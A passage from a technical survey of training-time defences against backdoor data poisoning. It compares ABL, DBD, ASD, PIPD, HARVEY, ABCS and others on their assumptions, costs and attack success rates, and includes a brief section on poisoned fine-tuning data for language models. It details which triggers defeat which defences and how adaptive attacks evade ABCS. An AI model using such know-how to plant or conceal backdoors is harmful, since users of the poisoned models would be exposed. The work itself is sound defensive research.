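One percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data is 2.6 billion tokens, about 6,200 times as many as the poisoned documents contain. A developer might accept discarding that much text if it included all the poison. Gradient ascent on the same text would be much harder to justify, because over 99.98% of the tokens being unlearned would be clean.

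A ranking by low loss would probably also miss this poison. A model can't learn to predict random tokens it hasn't seen before, so its loss on the gibberish should stay high. Isolating the 1% of samples with the lowest loss would then remove only clean text.

### Rules without a fixed rate

A larger fixed rate does more harm on clean data. Chen, Wu and Zhou found that DBD and a similar method, ASD, wrongly flagged many clean samples because they treat half of the dataset as poisoned. If 10% of CIFAR-10 were poisoned, even a split that put every poisoned image in the suspect half would also put 20,000 of the 45,000 clean images there.

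One alternative is to set a threshold on a score and let the number of suspects vary. HARVEY, from *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trains a reference model to learn the backdoor and scores each sample with the loss $C(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the sample's label and $C$ is a constant. It flags samples with a loss below $C/2$, meaning $p > 1/2$. This assumes the reference model has learned the backdoor well and most clean samples badly. If there is no backdoor, the reference model can only learn clean samples. HARVEY's good results on unpoisoned data depend on a later step that returns many of the flagged samples to the training set.

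ABCS sets its threshold from the data. It measures how uncertain the model is about each sample and uses the average over correctly classified samples to decide how many of the most uncertain samples to keep. Under the Blend attack, this kept 54% of CIFAR-10, 33% of the traffic signs and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet. The rule assumes that the model is unusually certain about poisoned samples and can do without the clean samples discarded with them.

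The second assumption held in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, but it depends on how the threshold is set. When they included misclassified samples in the average, ABCS kept only 49% of Tiny-ImageNet, and accuracy fell from 61.1% to 38.5%. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a few more poisoned samples got into the selected data, but the ASR stayed below 5%.

A defence can lose clean accuracy even if it varies its isolation rate or avoids isolation altogether. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* classes CBD as adaptive, yet CBD lost almost 18 points of accuracy on unpoisoned traffic signs. The decoy-shortcut defence doesn't isolate samples, but adds a branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. Its clean accuracy was relatively low against BadNets and Blend when only 1% of the data was poisoned, perhaps because the branch had so little poison to learn that it absorbed part of the ordinary task.

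A defender with trusted data can choose the threshold by its error rate on that data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned fine-tuning data for language models, tested a filter that looks for words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The researchers set it to flag 5% of the samples in Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers. Choosing the threshold this way assumes that the trusted data resemble the clean part of the suspect data. It also fixes in advance the share of clean data that will be flagged, and 5% is more than ABL isolates.

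Another filter in the same study uses a language model as a judge and has no quota. In its basic version, the judge reads 1,000 samples, lists suspicious themes and then removes samples that match them. This assumes that the poison has a recognisable theme and appears among those 1,000. If 90 of 100,000 samples were poisoned, a random 1,000 would contain none of them about 41% of the time.

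## How do later defences separate clean data from poisoned data?

ABL ranks the samples once, after 20 epochs, and never corrects the result. Later defences use a different signal, repeat the split as training goes on, or both.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) sorts training-time defences by the model they rely on. DBD and ASD try to train a clean model and flag the samples that don't fit it. ABL uses a model that may already have learned the backdoor, and flags the samples that fit it best. Several later methods, including HARVEY, deliberately strengthen the backdoor to make the poisoned samples stand out more.

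### DBD treats poison as wrong labels

Decoupling-based defence (DBD), published in 2022, exploits the fact that a dirty-label attack works through its false labels. A network that sees only pictures has no reason to connect a sticker with the class "aeroplane". *Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes three stages:

1. DBD trains the network on the images for 1,000 epochs without using any labels. In this kind of self-supervised learning, a network typically learns to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture.
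2. It brings in the labels and trains only the final layer for ten epochs.
3. It ranks the samples by loss and removes the labels from the half with the highest loss. It then trains the whole network for 200 epochs by semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled samples.

After the first stage, a ship with a sticker should have a representation close to those of other ships. The attacker's label "aeroplane" then conflicts with thousands of ships labelled "ship", so the loss on the poisoned sample stays high. DBD treats the wrong label as label noise, as it would any labelling error in a dataset. It therefore treats samples with a high loss as suspect, unlike ABL, which looks for a low loss.

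For the ranking, DBD borrows a loss designed for noisy labels, called symmetric cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SCE}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}}$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction. HARVEY later uses reverse cross-entropy alone. The weights α and β are 0.1 and 1 for CIFAR-10.

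DBD needs no clean data, and it still trains on the suspect images, without their labels. But the ranking works only if the final layer learns the clean samples faster than the poisoned ones during its ten epochs, which is the opposite of what ABL assumes. If the triggered images share a feature in their representations, the final layer can link it to the target class.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* measured the share of poisoned samples that DBD placed in its suspect half, where a random split would place 50%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the share was 85% for BadNets but only 42% for Blend. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was below 5% for all five dirty-label attacks, so the half that kept its labels had a poisoning rate of 19–20%, about twice the original rate. The paper attributes the low Tiny-ImageNet figures to the difficulty of learning the clean task, which has 200 classes.

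Clean-label poison has correct labels, so they don't look like noise. In the same test on CIFAR-10, DBD's suspect half contained 50.5% of the clean-label poison, no better than chance.

### ASD grows a clean set from a few trusted images

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, start with ten images per class that they know to be clean. Their method, adaptively splitting defence (ASD), keeps a clean pool with labels and a suspect pool without them. It minimises

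$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_C}\ell_s(x,y) + \lambda\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_P}\ell_u(x)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_C$ is the clean pool and $\mathcal{D}_P$ the suspect pool. The supervised loss $\ell_s$ uses the labels, while the unsupervised loss $\ell_u$ uses only the images. As in DBD, a poisoned picture of a ship can still teach the network something about ships.

The clean pool grows in three stages, and ASD reselects its members every epoch. For the first 60 epochs, it takes the lowest-loss samples from each class, adding ten more per class every five epochs. Selecting equally from every class stops a few easy classes from filling the small pool. Between epochs 60 and 90, it takes the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class. This reduces the risk of drawing poisoned samples from the target class to fill a quota.

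By this point the network has learned most clean samples, but some hard ones still have a loss as high as the poison. To separate them, ASD makes a temporary copy of the network and trains the copy's last three layers for one epoch on all the data with the original labels. It then measures how far the loss on each sample has fallen:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \ell(f_\theta(x),y) - \ell(f_{\theta'}(x),y)$$

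where $\theta$ are the parameters before that epoch and $\theta'$ those after it. Suppose a poisoned ship and an unusual photograph of a cat both start with a loss of 4. If the losses fall to 0.1 and 3.5, the differences are 3.9 and 0.5, and ASD adds the cat to the clean pool. It then discards the copy, so the main network doesn't learn from the poisoned labels. Without this third stage, clean accuracy reached only about 80% in their tests.

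In the earlier stages, poisoned samples have a high loss because the network has trained mainly on trusted labels. The final stage uses the opposite signal, based on ABL's observation that models learn poisoned samples quickly.

The trusted images don't all have to be clean. In tests on CIFAR-10, ASD still worked when one to three of the 100 were poisoned, but with four it failed against Blend and a clean-label attack. Poisoned images carry the target label, so those four would presumably be four of the ten trusted images for that class.

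A defender without trusted CIFAR-10 images can also start from 100 clean ImageNet photographs. Gao and colleagues used these to prepare an initial network, and ASD then raised its clean accuracy from about 52% to over 92%. *Bi-Perspective Splitting Defense*, by Shen and colleagues (2025), removes the need for trusted images by combining the loss with information about the images' content.

### PIPD refines the suspect set in rounds

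Chen, Wu and Zhou use ABL's ranking only as a starting point. Their method, progressive isolation of poisoned data (PIPD), trains a network with the LGA loss for 200 epochs. It takes the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as an initial suspect set and the 20% with the highest loss as a clean reference set. The other 79% are not yet assigned to either set.

PIPD then looks for the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. Each layer of an image network has many channels, which respond to different visual features. For channel *i* of layer *l*, PIPD computes

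$$d_i^l = \max_{x\in\mathcal{P}_p} f_i^l(x) - \left(\mu_i^l + 3\sigma_i^l\right)$$

where $f_i^l(x)$ is the channel's response to sample $x$ and $\mathcal{P}_p$ is the suspect set. The mean $\mu_i^l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i^l$ come from the clean reference set. If clean samples produce an average response of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the strongest response among the suspects is 4.0, then *d* is 2.4.

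PIPD selects the channels with the largest *d* in every layer, adds up each sample's responses in those channels and clusters the totals into two groups. The clean group joins the reference set for the next round, which improves the estimate of normal responses and therefore the choice of channels. The initial 1% of suspects stays the same in all eight rounds.

The defence can need more than one round. With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, the model that Chen, Wu and Zhou trained after one round still had an ASR of 99.8%, but the ASR fell to 0.5% after two rounds. The defence needed three rounds against Blend.

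Because the formula uses the suspects' maximum response, a few poisoned samples can reveal a channel even if most of the suspect set is clean. When Chen, Wu and Zhou tested PIPD against five attacks using suspect sets that were up to 80% clean, it caught at least 99.6% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged at most 0.62% of the clean ones. PIPD therefore doesn't need the almost pure suspect set that ABL uses for unlearning.

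But even those suspect sets contained about 100 poisoned images. On a dataset with no poison, the clustering would still return two groups, as activation clustering does. The threat model avoids this problem by assuming the defender already knows the dataset contains poison.

In the main comparison, with a 5% poisoning rate for most attacks, PIPD caught an average of 99.95% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones. ABL caught 90.6% and wrongly flagged 1.1%. ABL usually isolates 1% of the data, but that would be only 500 images, too few to include 90% of the 2,500 poisoned ones. It must have isolated about 5% in this test, which is close to the true poisoning rate, a figure a real defender wouldn't know.

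PIPD trains its final model with ordinary descent on the clean samples and a restricted form of gradient ascent on the suspects:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_c}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_b}\big[\mathbf{1}(f_\theta(x)=y)\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}(f_\theta(x)=y)$ is 1 while the model still predicts the suspect's label and 0 otherwise. Ascent on a sample therefore stops once the model predicts another class. ABL's unlearning has no such stopping point. When Chen, Wu and Zhou applied both kinds of unlearning to the same suspects, clean accuracy stayed high with this factor and fell sharply with ABL's method.

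### CBD and V&B use a backdoored model as a contrast

CBD trains two networks. The first trains normally on the poisoned data for only a few epochs. If backdoors are quick to learn, it should pick up the backdoor but little of the ordinary task. CBD then trains the second network on the task while pushing its representations to be independent of the first network's, so that either is as little use as possible for predicting the other. The second network should then learn the features that the first one missed.

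CBD needs neither trusted samples nor a set of suspects to discard, but it is hard to decide when to stop training its first network. If training stops too early, the network may not have learned the backdoor. If training runs too long, the network also learns useful features, and CBD pushes the second network away from those as well. The original implementation tries three, five and eight epochs and keeps the best result.

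This may explain why CBD loses so much accuracy on unpoisoned traffic signs. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* notes that traffic signs are easy to learn, so a network that has learned the backdoor differs less clearly from one that has learned the ordinary task. When the data contains no poison, the first network can learn only ordinary features, and the second is trained to avoid them.

In Victim and Beneficiary (V&B), the "victim" is the backdoored network that picks out suspect samples, and the "beneficiary" is the network that trains on the rest. V&B then uses semi-supervised learning on both sets, as DBD does, to improve clean accuracy and suppress any remaining backdoor. It needs no clean data, but like CBD it depends on a network learning the backdoor well enough to tell poisoned samples from clean ones.

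### HARVEY's four stages

HARVEY uses a backdoored detector too, but trains it over many rounds to become better at the backdoor and worse at everything else. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* argues that this is easier than training a clean detector on poisoned data, because the backdoor is the simpler task.

1. **Initial split.** HARVEY trains a network on all the data for 20 epochs. The half of the samples with the lowest loss becomes the first suspect set, and HARVEY discards the network.
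2. **Learning the backdoor.** A new reference model trains for 20 rounds. In each round, it trains for ten epochs on a set of strong suspects, then HARVEY runs one epoch of weak gradient ascent on the samples it considers clean. The updated model splits the whole dataset again, and the lowest-loss half of the new suspects becomes the training set for the next round.
3. **Second split.** HARVEY uses the reference model from the first round to re-examine the final suspects, and returns those with a high loss to the clean set.
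4. **Final training.** It trains a new network normally on the clean set and discards the remaining suspects.

The first split only needs to raise the poisoning rate in one half of the data. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all of them fall in the low-loss half, the rate in that half is 20%, up from 10% in the full set. Training on that half strengthens the backdoor, which makes the next split more accurate. In a test with the Blend attack, the split became stable after about ten rounds.

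The same feedback could work against the defender if the model learned the poison slowly. The first low-loss half could then contain a smaller proportion of poison than the original dataset, and later rounds would mainly reinforce ordinary features. HARVEY therefore still relies on ABL's assumption about learning speed, but it can tolerate a much less accurate first ranking.

The third stage deals with a side effect of the second. The final reference model is so biased towards the backdoor that it also gives most clean images of the target class their correct label with high confidence. Their low loss makes them look suspicious. The first-round model can still distinguish many of them from the poison. Using models from later rounds recovers fewer clean images, and accuracy falls.

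On CIFAR-10 with 10% Blend poison and ResNet18, HARVEY caught all 5,000 poisoned images but also discarded about 2,200 clean ones, 5% of the clean total. Although only 70% of the discarded images were poisoned, clean accuracy fell by just 0.6 percentage points.

A test with WRN16-1, a smaller network, supports the argument that the backdoor is easier to learn. On CIFAR-10, DBD averaged 69% clean accuracy, compared with 90% without a defence and 89% with HARVEY. A small network struggles to learn good features for ten classes without labels, but it can still learn a trigger.

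In *基于反向遗忘的后门毒化样本检测* ("Detecting backdoor-poisoned samples by reverse forgetting"), Yan and You (2026) similarly make a poisoned model forget the clean majority while reinforcing what it has learned from suspect samples, then separate the two groups by how uncertain the model's predictions are. Against four attacks, their method caught 99.28% of poisoned samples on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones.

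### Why can HARVEY split at C/2?

Ordinary cross-entropy compares the label's distribution $q$ with the model's prediction $p$. The distribution $q$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Reverse cross-entropy swaps them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\sum_k q_k\log p_k, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}} = -\sum_k p_k\log q_k$$

The reverse version needs the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, so it replaces each zero in $q$ with a tiny number $\varepsilon$. Let $C = -\log\varepsilon$ and let $p$ be the probability given to the labelled class. That class contributes nothing, since log 1 = 0, and the other classes share the remaining probability:

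$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}} = -p\log 1 + \sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,C = C(1-p)$$

The loss therefore lies between 0 and *C*, and its midpoint, *C*/2, always corresponds to *p* = 1/2. The table uses ε = 0.0001, which makes *C* about 9.21.

| Probability on the label | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | HARVEY's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | suspect |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.92 | suspect |
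| 0.50 | 0.69 | 4.61 | boundary |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 8.29 | clean |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.20 | clean |

A defender can use this threshold without knowing the poisoning rate or adjusting the threshold to the dataset. If the reference model has learned the backdoor well and the clean samples badly, most samples lie near one end of the range or the other, so the exact threshold matters little.

The paper gives ε as 0.00001 but *C*/2 as 4.6052, which is the value for ε = 0.0001. The mismatch makes no difference if HARVEY used the same *C* in the loss and the threshold. Otherwise, the real boundary was, at worst, at *p* = 0.6.

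*Two Sides of the Same Coin* also argues that reverse cross-entropy separates poisoned from clean samples better than ordinary cross-entropy. In its test, switching to cross-entropy lowered clean accuracy from about 93% to between 84% and 90%, because the clean set lost too many samples. But both losses fall as *p*, the probability given to a sample's label, rises, so they rank samples in the same order. The difference comes from the threshold. The test used a cross-entropy threshold of 5.0, which made HARVEY flag any sample whose label had a probability above 0.7%. A threshold of 0.69 would have given the same split as the reverse cross-entropy threshold of *C*/2.

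The advantage of reverse cross-entropy is therefore practical, because the midpoint of its fixed range is an obvious cut-off, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit and so no midpoint. The paper also reports that reverse cross-entropy improved DBD's split, but DBD divides the data by rank, so the improvement probably has another cause, such as a different cut-off or variation between runs.

### ABCS keeps the samples that stay uncertain

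Anti-backdoor coreset selection (ABCS), which Zhao and Wressnegger presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, selects a coreset instead of trying to find every clean sample. A coreset is a subset on which a model can train almost as well as on the full dataset. Many clean samples are redundant, so a defender can discard a large number of them to reduce the risk of keeping poisoned ones.

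Methods for choosing coresets often prefer samples about which the model is uncertain, since it has more to learn from them. Poisoned samples tend to be unsuitable because the model quickly becomes confident about them. Zhao and Wressnegger measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model gives one class all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. They average it over many epochs to get the cumulative entropy of sample $x_i$:

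$$\mathrm{CENT}(x_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{norm}_t\!\left(-\sum_{c} p_{\theta_t}(c\mid x_i)\log p_{\theta_t}(c\mid x_i)\right)$$

Here $p_{\theta_t}(c\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ in epoch $t$, and $T$ is the number of epochs. The function $\operatorname{norm}_t$ rescales the entropies in each epoch so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest 1:

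$$\operatorname{norm}(a_i)=\frac{a_i-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}$$

Without this step, early epochs would tend to count for more, because the model is then less certain about almost everything.

As an invented example, take three classes and three epochs.

| Epoch | Entropy range in dataset | Poisoned sample: probabilities | Entropy, then scaled | Clean sample: probabilities | Entropy, then scaled |
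|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40–1.09 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03, 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.05–1.05 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11, 0.06 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.91 | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.61, 0.67 |

In the first epoch, the poisoned sample's entropy is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.64, which scales to (0.64 − 0.40)/(1.09 − 0.40) = 0.35. Averaging the scaled values gives a cumulative entropy of 0.16 for the poisoned sample and 0.81 for the clean one. ABCS keeps the samples with the highest scores, so it would rank the clean one far above the poisoned one.

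Entropy also differs from loss in that it doesn't depend on the sample's label. Suppose the model hasn't yet learned the trigger and confidently classifies a triggered ship as a ship, although the attacker labelled it "aeroplane". The loss is high, so ABL would miss the sample, but the entropy is low, so ABCS would still discard it. A poisoned sample enters the coreset only if the model remains uncertain about it.

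ABCS starts with a ten-epoch warm-up that determines the size of the coreset. During the next 40 epochs, it trains on the whole dataset, unlearns the uncertain samples with smoothed labels so that they stand out more, and updates every sample's score. It then trains a model from scratch for 200 epochs on the samples with the highest scores.

On CIFAR-10, the coreset contained 54–58% of the dataset for all eight attacks. Its poisoning rate was 0.00% for four of them. Adaptive-Blend left the most poisoned images in the coreset, about 150 of the original 2,500, which made up 0.54% of the coreset. Average clean accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defence.

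Measuring uncertainty in one epoch isn't reliable enough. When Zhao and Wressnegger used single epochs to select 40% of CIFAR-10 under a Blend attack, most selections contained a lot of poison, though some contained little. The problem got worse late in training, when the model had become confident about clean samples as well. Averaging entropy over epochs nearly eliminated poison from the selection. Averaging the model's confidence in its top prediction, a seemingly very similar measure, worked much less well.

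ABCS also relies on the dataset having more clean samples than training needs. To test it on data with few spare samples, Zhao and Wressnegger removed the less informative half of CIFAR-10 and then poisoned the rest. ABCS adapted by keeping 75–77% of the smaller dataset, but clean accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. This loss was modest, though it may be larger for datasets with few similar images.

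### What each method relies on

| Method | Sign of poison | Trusted clean data | Split | Suspect samples | Assumption shared with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | High loss after learning features without labels | None | Fixed at half | Kept without labels | Loss separates the groups, but in the opposite direction |
| ASD | High loss, then a large fall in loss | Ten images per class, or images from another dataset | Membership changes, sizes mostly preset | Kept without labels | Poison is quick to learn |
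| PIPD | Strong response in selected channels | None | Adaptive, two clusters | Restricted gradient ascent | The lowest-loss 1% contains some poison |
| CBD | Features that a briefly trained model learns | None | No hard split | Kept | The backdoor is learned in the first few epochs |
| V&B | Response of a backdoored model | None | Set by that model | Kept for semi-supervised learning | The backdoor is easy to learn |
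| HARVEY | High confidence of a backdoored model | None | Adaptive, at *p* = 1/2 | Some returned, the rest discarded | Low-loss samples contain more of the poison |
| ABCS | Low entropy across epochs | None | Adaptive, from average entropy | Discarded | The model becomes confident about poison sooner |

The later methods are mostly less strict than ABL about the first ranking and the share of data to isolate. All except DBD still rely on the model learning the poisoned data unusually quickly at some stage. An attacker who slows that learning can therefore weaken several of them at once, even though they measure different things.

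### Running costs

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* timed five defences on the same type of graphics card. The table gives the total time for four of them as a multiple of ordinary training time.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| CBD | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| HARVEY | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| DBD | 37 | 39 | 36 |

DBD took over 19 hours on CIFAR-10, mostly because it trains for 1,000 epochs without labels. Ordinary training took about half an hour. HARVEY took 57 minutes, split almost equally between finding the poisoned data and training the final model.

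The figures for ABL and CBD exclude tuning. In its comparison, the paper reports the best results from six values of the threshold γ for ABL and several first-stage lengths for CBD. Gao and colleagues also searched separately for good ABL settings. A defender who did the same would need several runs, and couldn't choose between them by ASR without knowing the trigger.

Gao and colleagues found that ASD took 3.1 times as long as ABL on CIFAR-10, 3.6 times on traffic signs and 7 times on an ImageNet subset. They didn't time ordinary training, but if ABL takes slightly longer than that, ASD takes roughly three to eight times as long as ordinary training. PIPD needs 200 epochs before it begins to refine its suspects and 20 for the final model, so its training alone is about as long as one of ABCS's 200-epoch runs.

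In Zhao and Wressnegger's later comparison, ABCS took 0.97 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 0.75 times on traffic signs and 1.25 times on Tiny-ImageNet. V&B took 5.7 times as long on one of these datasets. ABCS saves time because its final model trains on less data. On CIFAR-10, 200 epochs on 55% of the images take about as much computation as 110 epochs on all of them, and this saving offsets the 50 epochs of warm-up and selection.

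These multiples aren't directly comparable with those in the table because ordinary training took longer in the later study. On CIFAR-10, it took 1.47 hours, compared with 0.52 in the earlier study. This reduced DBD's multiple from 37 to 12, although DBD's own running time barely changed, from 19 hours to about 18. ABCS took about 1.4 hours on CIFAR-10, longer than HARVEY's 57 minutes in the earlier study, but that study trained the final model for half as many epochs.

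## Which attacks still get through?

In 2026, Zhao and Wressnegger made the most direct comparison of the defences described so far, testing ABCS alongside five others. Each of the five failed against at least one attack, and which attacks got through depended heavily on the dataset.

### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Zhao and Wressnegger trained ResNet18 separately under each of eight attacks and averaged the results over five random seeds. They poisoned 5% of the training set, which for the clean-label attack CLB meant half of the target class. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of at least 95%. The table gives the average ASR with each defence.

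| Attack | ABL | DBD | CBD | V&B | HARVEY | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4% | 2.2% | 20.2% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Blend | 35.0% | 7.3% | 47.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| CLB | 1.5% | 3.9% | 14.7% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Input-aware | 3.1% | 99.8% | 8.4% | 13.9% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | 60.0% | 2.4% | 48.2% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| SSBA | 1.0% | 10.9% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
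| Low-frequency | 41.4% | 96.7% | 69.4% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 3.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 62.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% | 96.0% | 75.4% | 5.7% |

They count an ASR above 50% as a failure. By that standard only ABCS never failed, and its worst result was 5.71%, against Adaptive-Blend.

ABL almost eliminated the BadNets backdoor, reducing ASR to 0.36%, but WaNet's ASR still averaged 60% across five runs, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Five values between 0 and 100 that average 60 can have a standard deviation of at most about 55, so most runs must have ended with the backdoor either gone or almost intact. HARVEY's results against low-frequency triggers were similarly split, with a standard deviation of 51 points. A defender who trains one model and doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the backdoor was removed. HARVEY failed more consistently against Adaptive-Blend, varying by only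 four points.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* reported that HARVEY kept the attack success rate below 2% even in the worst case. It tested HARVEY against six attacks, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned, but not against low-frequency triggers or Adaptive-Blend.

### The dataset can reverse the result

Zhao and Wressnegger repeated the comparison on traffic signs and on Tiny-ImageNet, where they left out CLB because it didn't work. The attack success rates after ABL changed greatly.

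| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4% | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Blend | 35.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Input-aware | 3.1% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 60.0% | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| SSBA | 1.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Low-frequency | 41.4% | 84.6% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 62.4% | 0.2% | 76.1% |

WaNet was the only attack that defeated ABL on all three datasets. BadNets, the simplest attack, succeeded on traffic signs in about half of the runs. Adaptive-Blend failed almost completely on traffic signs, although ABL couldn't stop it on CIFAR-10.

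The zero ASRs on Tiny-ImageNet are less impressive because the models that achieved them classified only 35–47% of clean images correctly, compared with about 61% without a defence. These models may simply have learned to avoid the target class whenever the trigger was present, which may also explain ABL's lowest ASRs in 2021.

HARVEY's weak points were more stable. Low-frequency triggers had an ASR of 99.8% on traffic signs and 79.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, and Adaptive-Blend reached 96.7% on traffic signs. No other attack exceeded 7.1% on either dataset. ABCS's highest ASR on traffic signs was 7.9%, for Adaptive-Blend.

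The same researchers designed HARVEY and ABCS and ran all the tests. They used one value of ABL's threshold γ throughout, although they note that the best value depends on the attack.

Trusted data helped but didn't stop every attack. ASD, which starts from ten clean images per class, never failed on CIFAR-10 by the 50% standard, but left an ASR of 34.8% for Adaptive-Blend and 17.3% for WaNet. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested ANP and SAU, which use clean samples to repair a finished model. These left ASRs of 0.5–4.4% against BadNets, Blend, the input-aware attack and WaNet, not far behind ABCS, but usually with lower clean accuracy. That test didn't include the two attacks that the other defences were worst at stopping.

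### Attackers who know how ABCS works

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to get past it. ABCS discards samples the model quickly becomes confident about, so most of the adaptive attacks Zhao and Wressnegger tried on CIFAR-10 were meant to keep the model uncertain about the poison.

Poisoning only images that the model finds hard raised the ASR after ABCS to 11.7% for Adaptive-Blend and 8.2% for low-frequency triggers, but it stayed below 7% for the other five attacks. A more elaborate search for hard images, tested with Blend and WaNet, left an ASR of at most 3.2%. Taking all the poisoned images from one class gave an average ASR below 5%, and mixing four kinds of trigger gave at most 2.1%.

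ABCS did worst in the test where some of the poisoned samples had random labels. When half of them did, the ASR after ABCS was 30.0% for the input-aware attack and 24.0% for low-frequency triggers. The random labels also weakened the attacks, which reached only about 71% without a defence. When a tenth of the poisoned samples had random labels, no attack exceeded 14% after ABCS. An attacker who needs the trigger to work every time would gain little from adding random labels, but one who can submit many triggered images might accept a success rate of 30%.

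These were the designers' own attempts to break their defence, and an outsider may find better attacks. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the 183 defence papers they reviewed considered an adaptive attacker at all.

### Sixteen defences with default settings

More than 73% of the 183 papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In November 2025, Abad and colleagues reported more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They tested 16 defences of all types against five attacks on four network designs, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and also tested unpoisoned data.

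The 2026 comparison used every defence's default settings, because the original papers rarely explain how to choose others for an unknown attack. The paper acknowledges that this probably underestimates several methods. Of the defences discussed here, it tests only ABL and CBD, so it provides no independent check on HARVEY or ABCS.

The table shows ABL's clean accuracy, averaged over the attacks and networks.

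| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| 0.5% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 64.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 53.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17.9% | 0.1% |

Poisoning itself explains only part of the fall on CIFAR-100. Undefended models averaged about 75% across the five attacks, while models trained with ABL fell below 18% at the highest poisoning rate. The fall at higher poisoning rates is also surprising, because more poison should leave fewer clean images for gradient ascent to unlearn. Abad and colleagues don't explain it.

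On ImageNet-1K, ABL's accuracy fell to chance level (0.1%) at every poisoning rate tested, and ASR means little for a model that is guessing. Average ASR was 0% at the two lowest poisoning rates, 33.3% at the next and 100% at the highest. Models that give every image the same class would produce figures like these, because each has an ASR of 100% if that class is the attack's target and 0% otherwise.

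Other methods also failed at this scale. CBD's accuracy was only about 30%. PDB, which plants its own defensive backdoor during training, gave some of the best results on CIFAR-100 but didn't finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift, which looks for a clean subset before training, worked well on ImageNet-1K, with about 71% clean accuracy and an ASR of at most 1.4%. But on CIFAR-100, its accuracy was about 12% or lower, and its ASR rose to 68% at the highest poisoning rate.

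Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets at 0.5% poisoning on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. A single good run is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, as ABL's results against WaNet also suggest.

### Why did ABL look harmless on unpoisoned data?

The accuracies of 79.9% and 69.7% in the top row of the table are close to those Abad and colleagues report for undefended models trained on clean data, which averaged 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K. ABL therefore appears not to have reduced accuracy here. This seems to contradict the 2026 comparison, in which ABL lost 11 points on clean CIFAR-10 and 25 on clean Tiny-ImageNet.

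The two studies used different datasets and networks, and perhaps different versions of ABL's unlearning stage, which could explain some of the difference. But ABL always runs ascent on its suspects, and at a poisoning rate of 0% all of them are clean images. Ascent should therefore harm the ordinary task at least as much at 0% as at 0.5%, yet ImageNet-1K accuracy was normal at 0% and collapsed at 0.5%.

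The most likely explanation is that the unlearning step didn't run, or had almost no effect, in the experiments without an attack. This is an inference from the numbers, as the paper gives no reason. If it is right, the losses that Zhao and Wressnegger measured are the better guide to how much ABL reduces performance on clean data.

### Which assumptions do the attacks break?

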